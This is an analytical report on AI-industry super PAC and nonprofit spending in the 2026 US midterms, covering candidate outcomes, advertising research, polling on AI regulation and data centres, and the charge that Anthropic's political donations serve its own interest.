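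That same week, the network presented Foushee to North Carolina voters as an opponent of Trump and ICE. Andrabi (2026) wrote in *AI Is the New AIPAC* that none of the ads supporting her mentioned AI. Andrabi has a stake in the argument as communications director of Justice Democrats, which backed Allam.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI groups in Texas also ran ads that didn't mention AI. This is weaker evidence about Public First, because Leading the Future's Republican arm accounted for more than three-quarters of AI groups' spending on congressional races there up to mid-March.

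The difference probably comes from the ads' different purposes. Issue ads have to promote a policy, and Public First Action had to do educational work to comply with its tax status and Anthropic's restriction. Super PAC ads are meant to elect a candidate, and Democratic primary voters in North Carolina may have cared more about immigration raids than about model safety.

Public First wants AI to be a normal campaign topic, but when a candidate wins after ads about ICE, other politicians have no reason to conclude from the result that voters reward support for AI safeguards. They may still notice that the group spent $1.6 million, and Fairshake hoped to influence Congress by getting politicians to notice its spending.

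### Objections to the network's choices

Andrabi mainly complained that AI companies on both sides were spending against politicians who promised to challenge the industry. He described the result as "electing the weakest Democrats in the bluest seats". Foushee's race is the best example, because the district is safely Democratic and Allam was the harsher critic of AI companies.

His other example, Junaid Ahmed in Illinois, does not apply to Public First. Leading the Future supported Ahmed's rival, Melissa Bean, and Transformer lists no spending in Illinois by either of Public First's partisan arms. In North Carolina, Public First's network reported spending only in support of Foushee and none directly against Allam, though money for one candidate in a close race hurts the other.

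The wider charge that the network preferred safe incumbents is mostly wrong. Among the federal candidates in the table, only Foushee, Maloy and Ricketts were defending their own seats, and they received about $2.9 million, a fifth of what the network spent outside the Bores race. Poindexter was challenging a Republican in a contest that Houghtaling (2026) called closely watched in *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really About*.

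Public First replies that AI rules will last only if both parties support them. Gage says one of the network's main beliefs is that both parties "have to own the issue", and Carson told CNBC that people from "pro-Trump to anti-Trump" recognised the need for government involvement. This is a good argument for supporting Republicans, both because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold and because a law passed by one party is easier for the other to repeal. Maloy's sponsorship of the SAFE AI Act is the kind of result the network hoped for.

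The argument does not explain the choice of Foushee over Allam, because the seat would almost certainly have gone to a Democrat either way. To defend that choice, the network would have to show that Foushee was likely to do more for its priorities, such as transparency and testing. Allam's support for a data centre moratorium does not show which candidate would have done more, since a moratorium would slow construction without requiring developers to test their models or report dangers. But a legislator willing to stop data centres might also have supported strict rules for models, and the network has not publicly explained why it thought Foushee was the better choice.

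Chan, Allam and Phil Lyman, Maloy's Republican challenger in Utah, also used the money to question their rivals' independence from the industry. According to Deseret News, Lyman presented the endorsement as proof that Maloy was helping Anthropic influence its own regulation. He also argued that she should have mentioned the group when she spoke in favour of AI data centres at a debate.

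## Whether the money changed who won

Bloomberg counted 10 winners among the 17 congressional candidates backed by the Public First network. Most of the network's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Leading the Future lost the general election races it is best known for contesting. The candidates' party affiliation explains these results much better than AI money does. Research on advertising suggests the money was more likely to change results in the primaries than in the general election.

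### The November results

The morning after the vote, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cited an Associated Press count of at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats taken from Republicans. The House figure later passed 40, according to Gage. Democrats won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

Gage gives results for nine of Public First's candidates. Scott Wiener in California beat another Democrat, and the other eight faced opponents from outside their own party.

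| Candidate | Party | Seat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manny Rutinel | Democrat | Colorado 8th | Won |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio 7th | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania 7th | Won |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska, Senate | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas 35th | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas 9th | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama 2nd | Lost |
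| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida 25th | Lost |

In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan reported that two of the network's super PACs had spent $4.8 million on Graham, while Gage found only $3.2 million in Transformer's tracker, which seems to miss some of the industry's late spending. The network also backed Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st District and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st, who both lost, and it won mainly in safe seats.

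### Why a win rate misleads

A political group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway, as White's figures for Fairshake show.

| Fairshake's races | Won | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 0 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| All | 84 | 8 | 91% |

If Fairshake had backed only 10 favourites, its overall win rate would have been 71%, with the same record in competitive races. Its 56% win rate in competitive races does not measure the effect of its money either, because some of the 10 candidates who won those races would have won without it.

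Primaries show a similar pattern. White's *Election results* examines the primaries for 88 seats where cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent money. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%. But only 72% of the money was spent on the winning side, because the groups spent more on some of the contests they lost.

Dollar totals can also mislead, because one expensive race can decide them. After the first results came in, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that the cryptocurrency and AI industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million of the losing money on the Ohio Senate race alone, so the totals provide little evidence about AI money.

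Public First won 10 of the 17 races on Bloomberg's list, or 59%. Transformer's figures and press reports show only 15 races, perhaps because Bloomberg also included politicians whom the nonprofit praised in issue ads. If Bloomberg's list includes all eight candidates in the table above, Public First won four of those eight races and six of the other nine. Some of the candidates in those nine races were unlikely to lose in November. Valerie Foushee, for example, was defending a safely Democratic seat in North Carolina.

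White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it "Toss-up" or "Lean" before the election, the two categories with the least certain outcomes. Three of the eight races, in Alabama, Colorado and Nebraska, are on her list, and Public First's side won two of them. The list covers only races in which cryptocurrency or AI groups spent during the general election, so the other five may also have been competitive.

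The date of a rating also matters, because Public First chose most of its Republicans before their primaries, when a seat could look much safer than it did in October. Republican legislators in Texas had redrawn the 9th and 35th districts in 2025 to help their party win them, and White notes that Alabama's 2nd had also been redrawn in the Republicans' favour. A fair test of the network's judgement would use the ratings from the day it started spending, while testing its ads fairly would also require the ratings from just before each vote.

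Leading the Future's record of no wins in three competitive races depends on which races count:

- Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, called South Carolina the only competitive race it had entered, which would make the record one loss.
- Its $509,000 for Buckhout went into her primary, according to White. She won the nomination, so by that measure the spending succeeded.
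- If primary spending counts, so should its support for Jay Feely in Arizona's 1st District, who also lost in November.
- It supported Jared Moskowitz, who beat Public First's candidate in Florida's 25th. HMP, the main Democratic super PAC for House races, spent more there than on any other seat, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*. Democrats evidently thought they could lose it.

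With Feely and Moskowitz included, Leading the Future has one win in five. That is still a poor record, but all five candidates except Moskowitz, a Democrat, were Republicans.

### Separating the national swing from the spending

The Democrat won or the Republican lost in seven of the eight races in the table of Public First's candidates. Public First's candidate won four of the eight, so party predicted the results better than Public First's support did. The exception to the party pattern was Ricketts, a Republican who beat an independent, Dan Osborn. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election, about 50 times what Public First had spent on Ricketts in his primary.

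November's results cannot show whether much of Public First's Republican spending worked, because that spending was meant to win primaries. Its money for Marques and Ricketts went into their primaries, White reports, and both won. Its ads against Daniel Franzese helped Singer win the Republican nomination in Florida. Marques and Singer later lost in the general election, but their defeats do not show that the primary ads failed.

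The Colorado race is a better test, since the network spent about $600,000 opposing the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, and he lost. But Evans had won the seat by less than one percentage point in 2024, so a much smaller swing than the one that gave Democrats 40 extra seats would have defeated him even without the ads. You Can Push Back, the super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, had also spent $977,000 helping his opponent, Rutinel, in the primary.

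Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing Public First's candidates with similar ones it did not support. They would predict each Republican's vote share from the district's past results and the national swing, then check whether those the network supported did better against their predictions than the others. But five Republicans is a very small sample. If candidates typically finish about four points above or below such a prediction, the average for five of them would vary by nearly two points through chance, which could easily hide a one-point effect from advertising.

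National spending totals also give conflicting impressions. Semblen found that the winner had more money behind them in 330 of 366 decided races, or 90%, but pointed out that incumbents and favourites raise more. Republican-aligned outside groups, however, spent $360 million more than their opponents and still lost several of the most expensive Senate contests, according to International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026). Because donors give to likely winners but also spend heavily on close races when their candidate is in trouble, neither total can show what would have happened with less spending.

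The same caution applies to the perfect record of the groups that Gage calls AI Populists. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance five, and all of them lost. Both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so there were 10 targets in total, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effects of the money and of the national swing are hard to separate. The swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, but one race is not much evidence of what Guardrails Alliance's ads can do.

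AI money may also have lost some candidates votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account. One ad attacked Buckhout because an AI super PAC supported her. If such attacks worked, Leading the Future's help in the primary could have hurt her in November. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the industry, assumes that Democrats and their allies would not have paid for these messages unless testing had shown that they worked. The ads are evidence that campaign staff believed the messages worked, but their effect on the vote is unknown.

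Supporters of regulation have been cautious about claiming credit for the Democrats' win. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results. Hashim thought AI had not decided most people's votes.

### What research finds about political advertising

Experiments avoid the main problem with election results because researchers choose at random who sees an ad. Any later difference between the people who saw it and those who didn't comes from the ad or from chance.

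The evidence that casts most doubt on whether campaigning changes votes is from Kalla and Broockman (2018). *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. On average, these methods had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters already had a party to guide them. Early contact sometimes changed people's minds, but the change faded before election day.

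Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot use party labels to choose. Most of the experiments did not involve television, so the average effect of zero is less certain for the ads that super PACs buy.

*The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 television ads on about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Some participants watched a campaign ad and others watched an unrelated commercial, then all answered questions about the candidates. The ads changed opinions of the candidates by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to rule out chance.

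Coppock and colleagues found similarly small effects for attack ads and positive ads, and during the primary season as well as the general election. But people already knew a lot about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The experiments also measured opinions right after a viewing, so they couldn't show how long an effect lasted or what happened when someone saw the same ad 20 times.

For congressional races, the most relevant study is *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022), which examined more than 4,500 general election races from 2000 to 2018. Campaigns buy television time for a whole media market, so two neighbouring counties in the same state can see very different numbers of ads if they are in different markets. The study compared such counties to check whether a party did better where it had a larger advantage in ads during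 the last two months. This is a quasi-experiment because the market boundaries had an effect similar to researchers assigning the ads.

Sides and colleagues found that each extra showing of an ad had two to four times as much effect in races for the House, the Senate and governor as in presidential races. In contests for lower state offices, such as treasurer, the effect was 10 to 19 times as large. Voters know less about these candidates, so an ad is more likely to tell them something new. The ads worked mainly by changing people's opinions of the candidates. Ads that brought one party's supporters to the polls should also have helped that party's candidates for other offices on the same ballot, but they found little sign of that.

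The researchers added in Newsday that the effect of each additional ad shrinks only slightly, even after a very large number of ads. This weakens the blogger danieleth's argument that Public First could compete with a richer rival because political money has diminishing returns. In a race between two unknown candidates, the side with more money could keep gaining from additional ads for a long time.

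The effects still tend to be short-lived. In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let researchers randomise where and when some of its ads ran. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber and colleagues, 2011) found that the ads raised Perry's support strongly, but that most of the gain had gone a week or so later. Lynn Vavreck, who worked on two of the other studies, told The New Republic that the effects of ads are "small and go away quickly" but can matter in a close race. Leading the Future's first ads against Alex Bores ran in December, six months before the June vote, so few voters were probably still swayed by them when they voted. The ads may have mattered more as a warning to politicians.

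Newer research has focused on differences between ads and between voters. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analysed 146 experiments that campaigns ran on 617 ads in 2018 and 2020. Some ads were meaningfully more persuasive than others, and standard theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which. Campaigns can therefore get more from the same budget by testing their ads. The benefit is greatest for groups that can afford to show their best ad widely, as both AI networks could.

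Online ads look weaker on average. *A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of ads against Trump, aimed at two million voters in five states. The programme did not change overall turnout, but slightly raised it among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and slightly lowered it among those who leaned towards Trump. In January 2026, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argued more generally that averages can hide effects on particular groups of voters.

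None of these studies quite covers the situation the AI networks faced, a congressional primary with several little-known candidates and large sums on both sides. Sides and colleagues studied only general elections. Kalla and Broockman's finding about primaries and the larger effects in less prominent races both suggest that ads matter more in such contests. According to Sledge, most of the networks' primary spending went to races where the outcome was in doubt.

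### Applying an estimate to the Manhattan primary

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 4,303 votes out of 107,890. The research can be used to estimate whether Leading the Future's attack ads could have changed the result.

The calculation starts with the 0.7-point effect that Coppock and colleagues found. If every voter saw the attacks and 0.7% switched from Bores to Lasher, about 755 people changed their vote. Each switch takes one vote from Bores and gives one to Lasher, so the margin changes by about 1,510. The table also shows effects two and four times as large, based on the range that Sides and colleagues found when they compared congressional with presidential races.

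| Assumed effect of the attacks | Voters who switched | Change in the margin | Enough to cost Bores the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 755 | 1,510 | No |
| 1.4 points | 1,510 | 3,021 | No |
| 2.8 points | 3,021 | 6,042 | Yes |

The attacks could therefore have decided the race, but only if their effect was near the top of this range. The calculation probably overstates their effect in one way, because some voters never saw the ads and others would have moved to one of the six other candidates, which changes the margin by only one vote. It may also understate their effect, because many voters saw the ads repeatedly and had no party label to guide them. The 0.7-point estimate is uncertain too, and the true figure could be zero.

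The table also leaves out the ads that supported Bores. His side bought more advertising than Leading the Future did, and by the same arithmetic, its ads could have gained him at least as many votes as the attacks took away. In that case, he might have lost by more if the AI groups on both sides had stayed out of the race. That doesn't settle whether he would have won if only Leading the Future had stayed out.

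### Whether the money works through fear or reassurance

Ads can influence Congress without changing many election results. Under Fairshake's model of rewards and punishments, a legislator may avoid a fight before any money is spent.

Attack ads could influence how a legislator acts even if they move few votes. Suppose a congresswoman has a 95% chance of re-election, and attack ads would lower it to 90%. She would still probably win, but her risk of losing would have doubled. If few of her voters follow AI policy, she gains little by taking that risk for one bill. Now suppose Public First promises to spend on her behalf, which brings her chance back up to 94%. That would remove most of her reason to give in, although it would not make her safe. Axios reported in June that Public First Action's fundraising could blunt the influence of the industry's super PACs.

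A threat works only if its target believes that the group will spend the money and that the spending will hurt. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores made the first belief credible in the spring, but its later decision not to attack anyone else weakened it. The November defeats are weaker evidence about the second belief than they appear, because a Republican's loss in a strongly Democratic year does little to show how an attack would affect a legislator in a safe seat.

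Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less, because those groups did badly while "safety PACs won big". The quoted claim seems right for Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together but too generous to Public First, since four of its five Republicans in the table lost. A Republican legislator could conclude that the network's support helps little in November. But the network's Republicans won their primaries, so its support may still help there, and a primary is the more serious threat to anyone in a safe Republican seat.

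Hashim also predicts that Congress will pass a stronger AI law than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027. Such a law would not show that fear of the industry had faded, because Democrats, with as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, could need only a few Republican votes, and many of the new members might have supported regulation anyway.

A better test would compare legislators the money can hurt with those it can't. Retiring members of Congress have no election to lose. Senators elected in 2026 do not face voters again until 2032, while every House member who wants to stay must run in 2028. If fear of the money affects votes, retiring members should be more willing than similar colleagues to vote against the industry, and House members in risky seats should be the least willing. If all these groups vote alike once party and past record are taken into account, fear probably has little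 effect on how they vote.

Leading the Future's threat looked strongest after it named Bores in November 2025 and much weaker a year later. Researchers could also check whether willingness to sponsor AI bills rose more over that year among legislators in vulnerable seats than among those in secure ones. Both groups saw the same polls and AI accidents, so a difference between them would suggest that fear of the ads affected sponsorship.

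Researchers could also run an experiment. Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites*, studied 1,169 state legislators and sent a randomly chosen group letters about the damage fact-checkers could do to their reputations. The legislators who received them were less likely to have their accuracy challenged afterwards. A similar experiment could send randomly chosen state legislators accurate information about AI super PACs. Some would read about the threat from one network and others about the offer of help from the other network, and researchers would then compare which AI bills they sponsored. This might change real laws, which is a serious ethical problem.

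*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the request revealed that the attendees were donors. But the experiment involved ordinary donors, not a multimillion-dollar threat, and it measured only access. A legislator can agree to a meeting without changing a vote.

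Successful deterrence would not show up in spending reports, because if every legislator gave in, Leading the Future would never need to buy an attack ad. The votes of retiring members could be better evidence once Congress votes on an AI law the industry opposes.

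## What surveys say about AI as a voting issue

Public First's strategy assumes that voters want AI regulated and that enough of them will vote accordingly. Surveys support the first assumption well. The evidence for the second is weaker and mostly concerns data centres. Voters took the anti-development side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, but people who oppose data centres often cite water, noise and electricity bills.

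### Where the 69% figure came from

Anthropic's February announcement cited a figure of 69% for people who say the government is "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". The figure probably comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a national poll with the same number and wording. Anthropic called the polling recent, but the poll was released on 16 April 2025, ten months before the announcement. By March 2026 the share had reached 74%, Courthouse News reported.

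For the March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) surveyed adults in general, many of whom don't vote in midterms. The wording is also very broad. "The use of AI" could mean deepfakes, hiring software or chatbots in schools, and someone who wants rules for those may have no view on what a frontier developer should publish. "The government" could mean Washington or the states. A person who thinks it does too little might welcome a federal law that overrides state laws, so the 69% is evidence of public support for Anthropic's call for regulation but not for its position on preemption.

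### How firm the support for regulation is

Other pollsters have found similar majorities. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* surveyed more than 1,600 people and found strong support in both parties.

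In March 2026, NBC found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, according to Rogelberg. A voter can hold that view and still doubt that Congress would regulate AI well. Answers about AI in general depend heavily on the wording of the question. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from David Shor's polling firm, Blue Rose Research, shows 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society. When the firm asked about AI's "future development", optimists outnumbered pessimists 44% to 41%.

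Support for regulation looks weaker when a question mentions a downside. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether they worried more about letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or about imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger worry for 43% and strict rules for 33%, while 23% were unsure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk.

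People seem more certain about specific proposals. The University of Maryland (2025) found that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five AI proposals then before Congress.

The public's main worries differ from the risks Anthropic wanted to regulate first, which were biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64% overall. Blue Rose found that 58% would prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for technology companies, even if this limited the companies' profits. Safety testing would do little for those workers, so voters who want AI regulated to help them might care little about the laws Public First Action supports.

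Many people also have no opinion on the details. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe. 56% said they didn't know enough to answer, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Asked about rules that AI companies had proposed for themselves, 43% thought the rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. This distrust is a problem for Public First Action, whose best-known donor is an AI company.

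### Why the rankings and the exit poll disagree

Blue Rose's deck ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Rogelberg gave the sample as more than 6,000 people. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a deck from March, ranked AI 30th of 40 and described the method. Blue Rose asked people to choose the most important issue facing America, using a technique called maxdiff. Each person chooses between a few issues at a time, and the pollster combines everyone's choices into a ranking of the full list.

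In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the think tank ITIF dismissed the first deck as a Democratic messaging document, noting that it ends with tests of which AI rhetoric wins support for Democrats. The criticism is fair for some slides, but a firm that wanted to promote AI as a campaign theme would have had no reason to rank the issue 29th.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* drew the opposite conclusion from Blue Rose's polling, that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. The two accounts can both be true, because AI ranked 29th and those three issues could be among the ten below it.

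The exit poll appears to show much more concern. Gage, citing Politico, reports that NBC found 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both describe the subject as "AI data centers". CBS was reporting its own exit poll, so its wording is probably more reliable than Gage's third-hand version. If so, voters were rating the importance of data centres, and the 56% figure is weak evidence of how much they cared about AI in general. American television networks have usually shared an exit poll, so the CBS and NBC results may not be independent.

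Two other polls suggest that few voters rank AI as the top issue. In NBC's October poll, only 3% of respondents called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

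| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject | Type of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | By March | AI | Choose between issues | 29th of 39 |
| NBC, reported by Reason | October | AI data centres | Name the most important issue | 3% |
| NBC exit poll, reported by Gage | November | AI data centres, or AI and data centres | Rate how much it mattered | 56% crucial or major |
| Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, reported by Mills | After the election | AI | What drove the vote | 1% |

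The type of question explains most of the gap. NBC's October poll and the exit poll apparently covered the same subject within about a month of each other, yet one produced 3% and the other 56%. A voter who cares most about prices and thinks data centres are raising her electricity bill could call data centres a major factor in the exit poll, along with several other issues. In October she had to pick one issue, and she would have picked the cost of living, as a plurality did.

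The date probably matters less. AI was rising quickly when Blue Rose ranked it and may have climbed further by November, but Buchanan's 1% suggests it was still far from the top.

Voters who call an issue a major factor may still vote the way they would have anyway. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mostly for Republican candidates. Similarly, hardly any of Buchanan's respondents said AI had driven their vote, but when he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

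*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the networks' ads in nearly 50 races largely avoided AI, which suggests that they did not expect the subject to win many votes. In July, Axios (2026) quoted Anthropic's wish to "raise the salience" of the debate, which implies that Anthropic thought voters were paying too little attention.

### The data centre ballot measures

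The ballot measures are better evidence of voters' commitment than a poll, because a town that bans data centres may give up jobs and tax revenue. Mills reported that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure to require reviews of data centres and other developments.

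Ohio had 21 of the 41 data centre measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Defiance, Sunbury and two other Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and three others banned all data centres. Some measures were milder, including advisory questions in Illinois.

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points out that most midterm ballots had no question on regulating data centres. The places that voted on one were probably those where a project or an organised campaign had already made the subject contentious.

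National surveys suggest that opinion elsewhere is similar. In a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, put opposition at 65% of 1,000 adults in August, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. If about two-thirds of people in most towns oppose data centres, nearly every town will vote against them, so the 40 to 1 score makes the public look more united than it is.

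It is harder to tell whether the issue moved votes for Congress. Newsweek rated members from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next morning were boosters. That means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Reason, however, cited an analysis that found Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue did less to distinguish Democrats from them. Democrats in difficult seats may also have used the message more, which could 
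explain their worse results.

### Why opposing a data centre is not support for AI safety rules

The most common objections to data centres have little to do with what AI models can do. When the Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, including noise. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that voters in battleground districts blamed data centres more than anything else for making energy prices worse, in a post-election poll by Hart Research. Climate Power, which released the poll, campaigns for clean energy and had an interest in that result.

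Campaign advertising probably reinforced the connection with bills. Climate Power cited figures showing that ads mentioning AI data centres cost $311 million, about four times what the AI super PACs spent on candidates. Democrats spent $234 million of that. Public First therefore had little control over what many voters heard about AI.

A data centre ban and a frontier safety law also do different things. If Piqua bans data centres, a developer can build elsewhere and release the same model without testing it, while a law requiring tests might not stop any data centre from being built. A voter can consistently want strict tests for dangerous models and a data centre in town for the tax revenue, or oppose the data centre and have no opinion about the tests. Anthropic needs data centres to train and run its models, so the backlash threatens the company as well as its competitors.

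Members of Congress treat data centres and AI regulation as separate subjects. On Newsweek's scale, Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' average positions on AI safety and regulation were close. A legislator who took the ballot results as a mandate to act could respond with rules on electricity prices without regulating frontier developers.

Opposition to data centres may partly reflect wider concerns about AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* argues that data centres became a proxy for larger disputes, including over the power of technology billionaires. At the webinar Mills covered, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was slipping out of their control, rather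 than being angry about one specific thing.

If they are right, some of the anger at data centres could become support for rules on AI developers, but a campaign would have to persuade voters that the two issues are connected. Pollsters could check how far this has happened by asking the same people about both. They could also show people pairs of invented candidates who differ in party and in their positions on AI testing, data centres and other issues, then measure how often a candidate's position on testing changes people's choice.

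## Whether the donation served Anthropic's own interest

The rules Anthropic asked for would exempt most small developers, so critics' most common accusation, that it wants rules only a rich company could afford, is weak. Self-interest is a better explanation for its support for export controls and for its own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026. But Anthropic also kept supporting state AI laws after the White House attacked it for doing so, when a company interested only in profit would have had good reason to stop.

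### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. A company can sometimes achieve this by asking for strict rules. A rule that costs the company $10 million may still increase its profits overall if the rule keeps a competitor out of the market.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X on 14 October 2025, four months before Anthropic's first gift, that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

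Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who ran its policy work. Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and argued that companies should be open about what they were building, according to 404 Media. Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that White House frustration with Anthropic had already been growing for months. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

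Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future planned to align itself with Sacks's views on regulation. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a former Google executive, told Rogelberg that the fight between the networks might never have happened if Anthropic had not been promoting state laws. Anthropic described its donation in its February post as a response to the other side's money. Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic was supporting state legislation before Leading the Future existed, and Leading the Future had raised its money before Anthropic gave any.

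Brad Carson has made the same accusation of regulatory capture against Leading the Future's donors. An industry can also capture its regulators by keeping the rules weak, so the term applies to either side's donations if the resulting policy serves the donors.

In February, Anthropic denied that the policies were for its own benefit, writing that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers. The point about scrutiny is true but doesn't rule out self-interest, because a rule that burdens Anthropic can still help it by burdening its competitors more.

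Dario Amodei gave a longer reply in a post on X in December 2026, which appeared in full in Chinese translation in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei wrote that he had read economic research on regulatory capture while working on California's SB 1047 in 2024. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that it makes little sense for critics to use the idea against AI regulation. He did not explain why, so testing the charge requires looking at the rules themselves.

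### Who would pay for the rules

Sacks's complaint about start-ups does not fit the frontier laws in California and New York, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It fits broader laws such as Colorado's better. Anthropic did not ask for such laws, but its opposition to preemption helped protect them.

The rules could still favour giant developers over medium-sized ones, because a safety framework or an audit may cost about the same regardless of a company's sales. If compliance cost $10 million a year, for example, it would take a larger share of a medium-sized developer's sales than of a giant's.

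| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $400 million | Exempt from the heaviest duties |
| $600 million | 1.7% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% |

A developer just above the threshold would pay more than 80 times as large a share as the biggest one. This gives the biggest companies an advantage, but probably one too small to keep a competitor out. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require audits only of developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Paying $10 million a year would add about 3% to that spending.

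The July proposals' financial effect on Anthropic is harder to estimate. If the government blocks a model, the developer loses sales for as long as the block lasts. A company with more customers loses more, but a newcomer with only one model might not survive the same delay. Regulators might demand stronger proof of safety from developers who let anyone download their models, because those developers cannot take a model back after releasing it. Anthropic keeps its models on computers it controls, so it could gain if regulators were stricter with downloadable ones.

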